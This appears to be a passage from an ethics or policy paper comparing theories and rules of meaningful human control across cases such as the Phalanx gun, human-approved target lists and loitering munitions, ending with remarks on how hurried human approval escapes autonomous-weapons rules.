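| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: tracking | Mostly met for missiles, less so for aircraft | Slightly better, if the operator knows of a friendly aircraft | Not met; most facts about the man make no difference | Not met if it can't recognise surrender |
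| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: tracing | Met, if an officer understands the gun | Met on the same condition | Perhaps met by whoever adopted the list | Perhaps met by whoever launched it |
| Ekelhof: control in the whole process | In the settings, readiness and orders | The same, plus the operator's consent | Depends on whether anyone checked earlier | In the choice of area, time and target profile |
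| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed without senior review | Allowed as semi-autonomous | Mostly outside its scope | Allowed after senior review |
| ICRC proposals | Allowed against missiles and warplanes | Not autonomous while a person must consent | Outside their scope | Banned |
| Geneva text | Covered; control may be indirect | Perhaps covered, because the gun can fire by itself | Usually outside, since a person approves each target | Covered; must comply with humanitarian law |

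The two modes of the Phalanx are almost the same in the first four rows. With a fast missile, the operator consents too late to add much information, so nearly all the control lies in what people did earlier. The operator's consent adds more when the gun is tracking a slow aircraft and the operator has heard over the radio whose aircraft it is.

Hurried approval of targets falls well short of what theories of human control require, but the policies largely don't cover it. An army could avoid the rules on autonomous weapons by having a person press a button to approve each name on a list. The same people would die as with an autonomous weapon, but officially a human would have chosen each of them.
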